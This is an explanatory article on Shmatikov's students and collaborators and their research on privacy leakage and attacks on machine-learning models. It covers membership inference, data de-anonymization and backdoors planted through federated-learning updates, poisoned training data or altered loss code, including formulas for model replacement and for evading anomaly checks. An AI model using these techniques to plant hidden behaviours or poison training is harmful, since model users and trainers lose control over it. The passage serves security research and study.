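# Vitaly Shmatikov's influence on machine-learning security and privacy through his students and collaborators

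## Who has worked with Shmatikov, and what did they go on to do?

Vitaly Shmatikov is a professor of computer science at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City. He works on computer security and privacy, and since about 2015 he has increasingly studied how machine-learning models leak their training data and how attackers can make them misbehave. Several of his former students and coauthors now lead research groups, and others work at large technology companies.

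Shmatikov grew up in Moscow and took his doctorate at Stanford in 2000. His thesis was on checking security protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages by which two computers agree on a key or two parties sign a contract. He used finite-state analysis, which models the protocol and its attacker as one machine with a limited number of states. A program then searches for a state in which the protocol has failed. After a period at SRI International, a research institute in California, he joined the University of Texas at Austin in autumn 2004, as Norman announced for the computer science department. By September 2015 he was visiting Cornell Tech. Campus Technology's *Deep Learning Privacy Research Gets Google Go-Ahead* (2015) described a Google grant for him and Adam Smith of Penn State to study, among other things, what deep learning systems leak about sensitive inputs. He joined the Cornell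 Tech faculty soon afterwards. In The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cyber Security Experts Join Cornell Tech Faculty* (2016), he said he most enjoyed finding an approach that shows a security or privacy problem "in a new light".

### The Netflix study

Shmatikov did his best-known early work, on anonymous data, with Arvind Narayanan, then his doctoral student at Texas. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better recommendation system and published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use. It removed the names but kept the ratings and their dates. Netflix assured subscribers that even someone who knew all their own ratings probably could not reliably pick them out of the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger who knew a handful of a subscriber's ratings could usually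 find that subscriber's record.

A popular safeguard at the time, k-anonymity, required the publisher of a database to decide in advance which columns might identify a person (birth date, say) and which held sensitive information (a diagnosis). The publisher then made the identifying columns less precise until at least k records shared each combination of values. Film ratings do not divide this way, because a colleague's opinion of an obscure documentary may be a secret to one attacker, while another may have heard it over lunch and could use it to identify the colleague's record.

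The attacker starts with a few films the target has rated, the approximate ratings and perhaps the approximate dates. A program scores every record by how well it matches these facts. Agreement on a film that n subscribers have rated carries a weight of 1/log n, so an obscure film counts for more than a blockbuster. If the best score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, the program picks the best record; otherwise it returns no match. It needs the second option because Netflix had released only about one-eighth of its subscribers' records, and the target's might not be among them. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted a target's record and ran the program again, it usually returned no match.

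A short calculation, for a simpler version of the program, explains why so few facts are enough. Suppose a record quite unlike the target's agrees with any one randomly chosen fact with probability below 1 − δ. It then agrees with all m facts with probability below (1 − δ)^m, and the chance that even one such record among N survives is below N(1 − δ)^m. To push that chance down to ε, the attacker needs

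m = log(N/ε) / log(1/(1 − δ))

facts. Since N sits inside a logarithm, doubling the size of the database costs the attacker only a fixed number of extra facts (one, if δ is a half). Real tastes make things easier still. For most Netflix subscribers, nobody else in the dataset shared more than half of the two people's combined list of films.

To measure the danger, Narayanan and Shmatikov drew records from the dataset and gave the program a few deliberately inexact facts about each. With eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates that could be off by up to two weeks, it singled out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates accurate to within three days, it singled out 68%. For the other 32%, it narrowed the candidates from about half a million to about eight, or from 19 bits of uncertainty to about 3. Even without dates, it identified 84% of subscribers from eight films, six of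 them correct, provided the films were outside the 500 most-rated titles.

Those percentages describe simulated attackers, whose knowledge came from the dataset itself. The test on real people was far smaller. The Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly, restricted automated collection in its terms of service, so the two researchers looked for only a few dozen IMDb users in the Netflix data and found two matches. One scored 28 standard deviations above the next-best candidate and the other 15, while for nearly everyone else the gap was no more than 2. The researchers could not independently confirm either match, though gaps that wide are unlikely to be chance. They called the result a proof of concept, and it is not an estimate of how many IMDb users an attacker could find.

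One of the two Netflix records contained the person's opinions of political documentaries, films about Jesus and films with gay themes, none of which their public ratings revealed. Narayanan and Shmatikov argued that the release was a problem if it exposed anyone at all, even if most subscribers did not mind who saw their ratings. They also pointed out that the damage lasts, because a person who later opens an account under a false name and mentions a few of the same films can be identified again.

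Much of the later machine-learning work follows the same procedure. Shmatikov and his co-authors pick an assumption that people rely on for privacy (in the earlier work, that removing names is enough), define exactly what an attacker knows, and measure on real data how often the assumption fails. In 2017 they applied this procedure to membership inference, which means using a trained model's behaviour to work out whether a particular record was in its training data.

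The Netflix paper won a "test of time" award in 2019. In a retrospective for the occasion, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) traced the core idea back at least 60 years. They thought the difference now was the amount of data that companies collect about each person. Since the Netflix paper, they and other researchers had shown how to identify people from location traces, credit card records and browsing histories. Narayanan and Shmatikov concluded that privacy should rest on provable guarantees, because the absence of a known attack proves little.

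The guarantee they meant is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change an algorithm's output, usually achieved by adding noise. A number called epsilon sets the limit. The risk grows in proportion to e raised to the power of epsilon, and specialists typically accept a value of about 1, so a company can adopt differential privacy with a high epsilon and still protect very little. Researchers had found that Apple's version used an epsilon of 16 per day. Narayanan and Shmatikov put this at over a million times the recommended risk and called it "differential privacy theater".

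### From Texas to Cornell Tech

UT Austin lists five doctoral students from Shmatikov's years there. Narayanan and Justin Brickell finished in 2009, Sooel Son and Suman Jana in 2014, and Martin Georgiev in 2015. Their theses ranged from database privacy to web server security.

Narayanan went on to Princeton and became known for work on AI policy, including the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. An interest in policy was already evident in the 2019 retrospective, which ended with the argument that privacy research would have little real effect unless technologists engaged with policymakers.

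Jana became known for testing neural networks. After a postdoctoral year at Stanford, he started at Columbia in 2016, according to Columbia Engineering's *Suman Jana*. There he and Junfeng Yang built DeepXplore, which, as Columbia Engineering's *Machine Learning 2.0* explains, generates confusing inputs and feeds them to the kind of networks that steer driverless cars. Jana has since moved towards formal verification, which aims to prove that a network behaves correctly across a range of inputs, and the α,β-CROWN family of verifiers he works on has won five consecutive competitions in the field. He probably picked up the habit of testing in Texas, where in 2014 he, Shmatikov and others published an automated way to test how software checks websites' security certificates.

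Shmatikov turned to machine learning with Reza Shokri, a postdoctoral researcher with a doctorate from EPFL in Switzerland. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, Shokri and Shmatikov (2015) proposed a system in which several parties jointly train an accurate model without sharing their data. It is an early form of what researchers now call federated learning, which trains one shared model from updates computed on many participants' devices, so that raw data stays with its owners.

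Shmatikov's first students at Cornell Tech worked on the weaknesses of such systems. Congzheng Song studied what models memorise and leak. Eugene Bagdasarian (spelled "Bagdasaryan" on earlier papers) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted during training that appear only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Bagdasarian's first major paper with Shmatikov showed how a participant in federated learning could plant one. Deborah Estrin, also at Cornell Tech, co-advised Bagdasarian, who dates the doctorate to 2016–2023.

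More recent students work largely on language models and on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, image or sound. In 2023, John X. Morris, Shmatikov and two colleagues recovered much of a text from its embedding alone. Rishi Jha, whom Microsoft lists as Shmatikov's doctoral student and a 2025 intern, also studies the security of systems that combine several AI agents (language models that use tools and take actions to carry out a task).

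The years of joint papers in both tables come from the *Vitaly Shmatikov* page on DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and from the researchers' own pages for newer papers. The first table covers doctoral students.

| Doctoral student | Where and when | Joint papers | Main examples | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvind Narayanan | Texas, finished 2009 | 2005–2013, 2019 | Netflix study (2008); *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009) | Princeton University |
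| Suman Jana | Texas, finished 2014 | 2011–2015 | *The most dangerous code in the world* (2012) | Associate professor, Columbia University |
| Congzheng Song | Cornell Tech | 2017–2021 | *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) | Apple, private federated learning |
| Eugene Bagdasarian | Cornell Tech, 2016–2023; co-advised by Deborah Estrin | 2018–2025 | *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020) | Assistant professor, UMass Amherst; part-time at Google |
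| Rishi Jha | Cornell, second year in 2025 | 2024–2025 | *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) | Doctoral student |
| Tingwei Zhang | Cornell Tech | 2024–2026 | *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2024) | Doctoral student; current status unconfirmed |
| Collin Zhang | Cornell Tech, since 2023 | 2024–2026 | *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) | Doctoral student |

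Postdocs and co-authors had looser ties to Shmatikov, and some of them were established researchers in their own right.

| Collaborator | Role | Joint papers | Main examples | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reza Shokri | Postdoc, Texas and Cornell Tech | 2015–2018 | *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (2015); membership inference (2017) | National University of Singapore; also listed at Google |
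| Marco Stronati | Co-author | 2016–2017 | Membership inference (2017) | Unconfirmed |
| Amir Houmansadr | Co-author in the Texas years | 2013–2016 | *The Parrot Is Dead* (2013) | UMass Amherst |
| Thomas Ristenpart | Faculty colleague | 2016–2025 | *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) | University of Toronto, on leave from Cornell |
| Emiliano De Cristofaro | Co-author | 2018–2019 | *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2019) | Unconfirmed |
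| John X. Morris | Co-author | 2023–2025 | *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) | Unconfirmed |
| Roei Schuster | Co-author; doctorate from Tel Aviv University | 2017–2025 | *You Autocomplete Me* (2021) | Co-founder and technology chief, Wild Moose |

Song's post at Apple may be out of date, since it comes from a personal page that lists no paper later than 2022. Ristenpart was never a junior member of the group. He joined the Cornell Tech faculty in the same round of hiring as Shmatikov, according to Biometric Update's *Cornell Tech adds four of the world’s leading cybersecurity experts to faculty*. He moved to the University of Toronto in January 2026, according to his page there.

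Sources differ on where Shokri was employed between 2014 and 2017. He was a postdoc at Texas and a visitor at Cornell Tech when he presented the joint work in a November 2015 talk, *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (Shokri, 2015). In a December 2016 talk, *Membership Inference and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Shokri, 2016), he gave Cornell as his employer. The Org's staff directory entry, *Reza Shokri*, lists him at Cornell Tech for the whole period from October 2014 to July 2017. The most likely explanation is that Texas employed him first while he worked in New York, where Shmatikov was also visiting, and that his job moved when Shmatikov's did.

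His current post is also unclear. The same directory lists him at Google from May 2025, but an undated NUS staff profile, *Reza Shokri*, lists him as an associate professor in Singapore. He may hold both positions, or the profile may be out of date.

Schuster and Shmatikov co-authored seven papers between 2017 and 2025, several of them about data poisoning, which means altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Schuster's doctoral adviser was probably Eran Tromer rather than Shmatikov. Schuster did his doctoral work at both Cornell and Tel Aviv, and DBLP's *Roei Schuster* lists his 2021 thesis under Tel Aviv University, where Tromer used to teach. He and Tromer also published together in 2016, a year before his first paper with Shmatikov.

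Collin Zhang began at Cornell in 2023 and has also interned with the team behind the Chinese language model Qwen. Zhang reports "working with" Shmatikov, which almost certainly means Shmatikov is the adviser. Shmatikov co-authored all but two of Zhang's listed papers.

Neither table is complete. Kirill Nikitin, for example, was a postdoc with Shmatikov at Cornell Tech and now works on biomedical privacy at Columbia's medical centre, according to Columbia University's *Kirill Nikitin PhD*. Some former collaborators have begun working with one another. Bagdasarian and Houmansadr run the AI Security Lab at UMass Amherst, and Shokri lists a 2025 paper with Bagdasarian, but without Shmatikov, on protecting networks of AI agents.

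## How did membership inference become a standard privacy test?

If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a particular disease, anyone who can work out that a person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis. Geneticists encountered this problem first. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed how to tell whether a person's genome was part of a research dataset by comparing the dataset's published gene-variant frequencies with those of the general population. Shokri, Stronati, Song and Shmatikov described their problem as essentially the same as Homer's in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which appeared at a security conference in 2017. Their attacker has no published statistics and sees only a trained model's answers to queries.

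### How the 2017 attack works

A model that sorts shoppers into 100 types returns 100 probabilities for each shopper. It tends to be more confident, and more often right, about shoppers in its training data. How much more varies between models and between types, so the attacker learns the difference from examples:

1. The attacker trains several shadow models, which imitate the target, on similar data. If the target came from a commercial service, the attacker uses the same service and need not know what algorithm it runs.
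2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and labels the outputs "in". The attacker then queries it with an equal number of unfamiliar records and labels those outputs "out".
3. For each shopper type, the attacker trains a separate classifier to tell "in" from "out".
4. The attacker sends the record of interest to the target and passes the answer to the classifier for that type, which estimates the probability of membership.

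The shadow models need training data, which the attacker may not have, so Shokri and colleagues also tried generating it. One method starts from a random record, changes a few features at a time and keeps the changes that raise the target model's confidence. It took about 156 queries per generated record. Against a Google-trained shopping model, the attack's precision (the share of records it labelled as members that really were) was 90% with generated data and 94% with real data. But it found only about half of the members with generated data, compared with nearly all of them with real data.

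The team used 197,324 shoppers' purchase records, Foursquare check-ins in Bangkok, 67,330 Texas hospital stays, census records and two kinds of images. They attacked models built with Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, as well as their own neural networks. Half of the records in each test came from the model's training data, so random guessing would give 50% precision. When the models sorted shoppers into 100 types, the attack's median precision was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's default settings. On the hospital data, precision exceeded 70% for half of the 100 medical procedures the model predicted. These results come from small models on 2016 services.

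The attack worked best against overfitted models, which perform much better on their training data than on new data. The figures below are for models trained on Google's service.

| Task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, 2 types | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases, 10 types | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Purchases, 50 types | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
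| Purchases, 100 types | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Locations, 30 types | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Census income, 2 types | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |

Overfitting cannot fully explain the leakage, because the location model had almost the same gap between training and test accuracy as the 100-type shopping model but leaked far less. Shokri and colleagues thought the number of types also mattered, since a model that sorts records into more types has to store more information about its training data.

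Returning only the predicted type, without probabilities, was a partial defence that cut the attack's accuracy on one shopping model from 92% to 66%. Penalising large parameters, a common remedy for overfitting, cut it to 77% and raised the model's accuracy on new data from 66% to 72%. A stronger penalty made the attack little better than guessing but left the model less accurate than it was with no penalty. Differential privacy protects against this attack by design, though it can make the model less accurate.

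The work was one of two papers to receive the 2018 Caspar Bowden Award for privacy research, according to NUS School of Computing's *Assistant Professor Reza Shokri wins prestigious award for privacy research* (2018).

### Leaks from models that are not overfitted

Song's next papers with Shmatikov gave reasons to doubt that a model is safe just because it performs as well on new data as on its training data.

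In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov considered a company that trains a model on its own secure computers but with somebody else's code. The code cannot send data out, so it hides the data in the model. For instance, it can make parameters positive or negative so that their signs encode the training documents. A text classifier stored 70% of its 10,000 documents with no loss of accuracy. If the attacker can only query the finished model, the code instead adds made-up training inputs whose labels encode the data. The attacker later submits the same inputs and reads the data from the labels the model returns. This method recovered 17 complete face images from a gender classifier, one bit per query.

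This was sabotage, so it showed how much a model can memorise but not how much it memorises in ordinary training. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) gave evidence that ordinarily trained neural networks memorised uncommon, random training data long before they reached their best performance.

Federated learning gives an attacker more information, because participants exchange updates throughout training. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), Melis, Song and colleagues, including Shmatikov, pointed out that a text model stores a row of numbers for every word. A batch of training text changes only the rows for the words it contains, so the update reveals which words were in the batch. If they include every word in a given record, that record was probably in the batch. The same method works for locations. On Foursquare data, it identified every record that was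 in the batch, with 99% precision for batches of 100 records and 62% for batches of 2,000.

Melis and colleagues also recovered facts that had nothing to do with the model's task. From updates to a gender classifier, they could tell when a particular person began to appear in another participant's photos. One of the systems they attacked followed Shokri and Shmatikov's own 2015 design, which allows participants to share only some of their updates, but doing so did not stop the leak. On image tasks, however, the attack weakened once more than about a dozen people took part, and a phone keyboard has far more users.

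Shokri meanwhile worked with Milad Nasr and Houmansadr on attackers who can see a model's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the training records would change them little further. An attacker can therefore calculate how much a candidate record would change the parameters, and a small change suggests that the record was in the training data. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) tested this attack on a public image model that was 82% accurate on new images. An attack that used only the model's answers was right 54.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the attack that used its parameters was right 74.3% of the time.

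In federated learning, a participant who only watched the updates could infer membership with 72.2% accuracy. Altering the shared model to fit the candidate record badly raised this to 76.7%, because if another participant held that record, their training quickly undid the change.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to know how companies process their data. In *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) turned the attack into a tool people could use to check whether a word-prediction model had been trained on their messages. Services that use these models often show a ranked list of words without probabilities. A model trained on a sentence ranks the sentence's rare words unusually high in that context. Its top suggestion usually stays the same, so ordinary accuracy tests miss the memorisation. The auditor counts how often the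 user's words fall into each band of ranks, and a classifier trained on shadow models uses these counts to predict whether the model was trained on the user's text.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that the test gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With a single query containing rare words, the test reached an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9, and with eight queries it was almost perfect. These models were much smaller and simpler than today's language models, but *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) still lists the method among earlier work on auditing text generators.

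### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers adopted the 2017 paper's test data as well as its method. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) lists 27 papers that used the 100-type purchase data and 17 that used the Texas hospital data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien, Nasr and colleagues called such attacks the "de facto standard" for checking whether a model is private. They also argued that most researchers had been scoring the attacks wrongly.

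Carlini and colleagues objected to judging attacks by their average accuracy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about each person, but only the first is a real threat to anyone. They examined a simple attack that labels a record a member when the model makes little error on it. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of records it most confidently labeled members.

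Testing on equal numbers of members and non-members hides a further problem. Take an attack that catches 60% of members at a 10% false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members). In a balanced test its precision is 86%. Now suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidates, of whom 1% are members. The attack catches 60 of the 100 members and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 others, so only 60 of its 1,050 accusations are right, or about 6%. In general,

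precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of candidates who are members, T is the share of members the attack catches and F is the false-positive rate. When members are rare, F has to be tiny.

Carlini and colleagues therefore measured what share of members an attack identifies at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. In their tests on two standard collections of small photos, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the 2017 attack identified 0.3% and 1.6% of members, while their own Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) identified 8.4% and 27.6%. If 1% of candidates were members, as in the example above, LiRA would raise precision from 3% to 46% on CIFAR-10 and from 14% to 74% on CIFAR-100.

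LiRA keeps the shadow models but replaces the classifier. The attacker trains up to 256 shadow models, half with the record in question and half without, and fits a bell curve to each half's confidence in the record's correct label. The attacker then checks which curve better fits the target model's confidence in that label. Using separate curves for each record matters because a typical photo of a truck is easy to recognise whether or not it was in the training data.

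Training hundreds of models is expensive, and Shokri's group responded with a cheaper attack called RMIA. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, compare the record x with many random records z from the same population:

LR(x, z) = [Pr(x | θ) / Pr(x)] / [Pr(z | θ) / Pr(z)]

Here θ is the target model, Pr(x | θ) is the probability it gives to x's correct label, and Pr(x) is the average of that probability over the shadow models. The numerator measures how much better the target predicts x's label than the shadow models do, and the denominator does the same for z. The record's score is the share of random z for which the ratio is at least γ, a threshold of 1 or more. If the score reaches a second threshold, β, the attack classifies x as a member. With γ set to 1, the expected false-positive rate is 1 − β, so an auditor can choose that rate in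 advance.

With a single shadow model on CIFAR-100, RMIA identified 2.06% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, against 0.54% for LiRA. With 254 shadow models each, the figures were 11.35% and 10.85%, so RMIA's advantage is mostly that it needs fewer shadow models. RMIA performed poorly against models trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, identifying just 0.06% of members with one shadow model. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reported an attack that raises the share of members identified at low false-positive rates by over 25% compared with strong existing methods.

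### From attack to audit

Shokri's group distributes its attacks as free software called Privacy Meter. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues cited the tool, by Murakonda and Shokri, as one of the libraries behind "most production privacy analysis". The group has since added code for RMIA and for a 2025 method that estimates how much of a dataset a model used.

An auditor often needs to know whether the training data included a record or something close to it, not just the exact record. A mirrored photo, for example, is technically a different record but reveals just as much about the person in it. In *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, Tao and Shokri (2024) found that an attack's AUC could fall by 20% when they tested mirrored photos instead of the originals. They presented a method at a 2025 conference that tests whether any training record lies within a chosen distance of the candidate, by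 sampling points in that range and combining their scores. In the hardest image tests, it improved on the ordinary attack by only 5%, using at most 15 samples.

Copyright holders have a different question: how much of their work did the model use? US courts weigh the amount taken when they decide whether a use was fair. Counting the records that an attack flags gives the wrong answer, because the attack makes mistakes in both directions. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, correct for this with

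share used = (m − F) / (T − F)

where m is the share of records flagged. If an attack with T = 60% and F = 10% flags 30% of a publisher's books, the model probably trained on about 40% of them. The estimates by Tong and colleagues, who include Shokri, were off by less than 10 percentage points on average, even with one shadow model. An attack too unreliable to settle the status of any one book can still give a useful total, because the method corrects for its average error rates.

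Training even one shadow model may be impractical for someone suing the maker of a very large system. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, instead generate artificial records that cannot have been in the training data and use them for comparison. They report reliable estimates of dataset usage for large image generators.

It is less clear whether any of this would satisfy a regulator. *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (2024) notes that privacy laws give people the right to know how their data is used, but objects that membership inference offers no guarantee about how often it wrongly flags data as used. RMIA partly addresses this by letting an auditor with suitable comparison data adjust the error rate. The papers by Song, Shokri and their colleagues cite privacy and copyright law as reasons to develop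 these tests, but this is not evidence that regulators have adopted them.

### Do the attacks work on language models?

Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on large language models. The best attacks need shadow models, and training enough of them at this scale is usually impractical. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains that without them, an attack cannot reliably tell a predictable passage the model never saw, such as a cliché, from a difficult one it trained on. Some researchers have therefore proposed testing for whole collections of an author's work instead of single passages.

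The case for the attacks is stronger after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, again including Shokri, fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on film reviews and news articles and had it write synthetic versions in *The Canary's Echo* (2025). Organisations may release such text to try to protect the originals. The attacker saw only the synthetic text, counted which word sequences it contained and checked whether they made a candidate record look more likely than usual. AUC was 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news. The synthetic text therefore leaked information about the originals, but AUC is an average of the kind Carlini and colleagues warned about, and these scores do not mean that an attacker could confidently identify individual records.

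Meeus and colleagues also planted test passages, known as canaries, in the training data. A canary had to appear eight times as often to be as easy to detect from the synthetic text as from the model itself. Bizarre canaries, the usual choice, worked badly with synthetic text because the model memorised them but was unlikely to repeat them in an ordinary review. Canaries that began normally and ended strangely were easier to detect, so an audit that uses only bizarre ones could make synthetic text look safer than it is.

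Tests for whole datasets have also produced encouraging results. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports high accuracy using only a language model's written responses, without its probabilities. On this evidence, a publisher with thousands of documents has a much better chance of proving that a model used them than a blogger with one post. Authors can improve their odds by adding invisible marks to their documents before a developer collects them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a way to add such marks and later test a fine-tuned model for them, with few false alarms.

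## How did backdoor research spread beyond federated learning?

Shokri and Shmatikov designed their 2015 joint-training system for organisations, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their records. Participants send updates to a server, which adds them to a shared model. Melis and colleagues studied what those updates leak. Bagdasarian and Shmatikov instead studied the danger of a participant sending updates designed to corrupt the model.

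### Taking over a shared model

Backdoors in neural networks were not new. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted them by data poisoning, adding a pixel pattern to some training images and giving those images the wrong label. Federated learning dilutes this kind of attack, because the server averages the attacker's update with many honest ones. Bagdasarian, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2020, found a way round the averaging. (Systems that apply each participant's updates directly, as the 2015 one did, were "trivial to backdoor".)

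In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to a random group of participants, who train it on their own data and send it back. The server then combines their changes:

G′ = G + (η/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G)

G is the current shared model, Lᵢ is the model that participant i returns, n is the total number of participants and η is a learning rate set by the server. The sum covers only the participants in that round. An attacker who wants the new shared model to be a backdoored model, X, submits

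G + (n/η)(X − G)

The factor n/η cancels the server's scaling. Bagdasarian and colleagues called this model replacement.

Suppose ten participants with equal weight take part in every round, so that n/η is 10, and the attacker wants to change one of the model's parameters from 2.0 to 2.3. Submitting 2.3 would move the shared parameter by only 0.03, so the attacker multiplies the change by ten and submits 5.0. The server divides that change of 3.0 by ten, and the parameter ends up at 2.3, provided the other nine participants' changes roughly cancel out. Those changes tend to cancel out late in training, when the model has already learned what its users have in common. Backdoors planted very early in training soon disappeared.

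In an image test, Bagdasarian and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 photos among 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each training round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of striped walls. Unaltered photos can trigger this kind of backdoor. One malicious update in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on other photos. The success rate gradually fell as honest participants kept training.

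The conditions favoured the attacker. Only the attacker had training photos with the chosen feature, and the success rate was measured on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of just three photos. When honest participants have similar photos, the attack still works, but the backdoor fades faster.

The second test used a model that predicts the next word, trained on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 of them participating in each round. The attacker wanted it to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and the same method could be used to promote a brand. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of the participants, or eight people, succeeded 50% of the time on average. Ordinary data poisoning required 2.5%, or about 2,000 people, for a similar effect, according to the paper's results section (its introduction gives 400). A single update could also plant ten such backdoors, each at least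 90% successful, while reducing ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point.

An update scaled up a hundredfold, as in these tests, ought to stand out. But because updates leak private information, federated systems can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined total. The server then cannot inspect any one participant's contribution or trace a bad result to its source. Even a server that could see individual updates might miss the attack. People's data differ so much that honest updates vary widely, and the attacker can train the backdoored model to look normal by minimising

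α × (error on the normal and backdoor tasks) + (1 − α) × (how unusual the model looks)

where α sets the balance between the two aims.

Some alternatives to averaging made matters worse. A method called Krum picks the one submitted model closest to its neighbours, so an attacker only has to submit a backdoored model very similar to the current one. Taking the median of the updates limited the attack, but it cut the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

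Bhagoji and colleagues were working on similar attacks at about the same time. Bagdasarian and colleagues said that this work modified their own method, was published several months after their first draft, and needed the attacker to take part in every round. Other researchers credit both groups with model replacement.

### How realistic is the attack?

Google uses federated learning in its phone keyboard, so it had reason to check whether such systems could be backdoored. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people and tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike Bagdasarian and colleagues, they let honest participants have correctly labelled examples of the digits under attack. The attack was weaker when the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of participants.

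They also found a simple defence: capping the size of each update. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. A cap of 3 stopped an attacker who took part in every round, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A cap of 5 was too loose by itself but worked better when the server also added a little random noise. Bagdasarian and colleagues had tried capping and noise on their word predictor, but settings strict enough to stop the attack also made the model much less accurate. Recognising digits is a far simpler task than choosing among 50,000 words, which may explain some of the difference.

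The subtitle of *Attack of the Tails*, "Yes, you really can backdoor federated learning", is a reply to a paper by Sun and colleagues. The attack uses unusual inputs. Honest participants seldom have such inputs in their data, so their updates seldom correct the model's behaviour on them. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of federated poisoning attacks and defences, cites both papers.

Houmansadr, who had worked with Shmatikov in Texas, joined the sceptics. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) pointed out that some researchers assumed an attacker could control 25% of participants. For a keyboard with a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. They suggested realistic limits of 0.1% for an attacker who can only poison data on the phones and 0.01% for one who can break into the phones and rewrite their updates.

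Bagdasarian and colleagues' word-prediction attack needed to control 0.01% of users, which is within the stricter limit. That was eight Reddit users in the simulation, but it would be 100,000 phones on a keyboard with a billion installations. At Shejwalkar and colleagues' price of $25 per device, the phones alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to break into them and avoid detection.

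With 0.01% of participants compromised and no defence, Shejwalkar and colleagues' strongest attack cut accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%. With simple defences, compromising even 1% of participants usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But these attacks were meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged. The results are therefore good evidence about the cost of recruiting phones, but only weak evidence of how well the defences would stop a backdoor.

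All these experiments predate 2025, and the argument has continued since. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) accepts that model replacement can be highly effective but calls it less realistic, since the attacker has to wait until the model has nearly finished training and then submit a drastically altered one. The paper describes submitting backdoored updates over many rounds as more realistic, though a lone attacker's backdoor may fade between updates.

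Newer defences try to discard less of the work of honest participants. *FedSurrogate* (2026) describes a server that finds the layers of a suspicious model where the backdoor is concentrated and replaces them with the same layers from the most similar trusted participant's model. The server keeps the rest of the suspicious model, so a participant flagged by mistake still contributes. This requires comparing individual models, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. The field also lacks a settled account of when such defences are guaranteed to work, and *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes itself as a step "toward a theory" of federated backdoors.

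On this evidence, model replacement is a serious threat to a system that simply averages the updates it receives, especially if the system is small or easy to join. A phone keyboard system with many users and a cap on updates is much harder to attack.

### Poisoning code, words and opinions

An attacker who cannot join the training may still be able to supply the software for it. A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are, and the code that calculates the loss often comes from open-source libraries. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasarian and Shmatikov (2020) altered only that code. During training, the altered code makes backdoored copies of the incoming data, calculates the model's error on them and adds this to the normal loss. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model and cannot adjust the balance between the two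 losses by hand, so an optimisation method sets it automatically.

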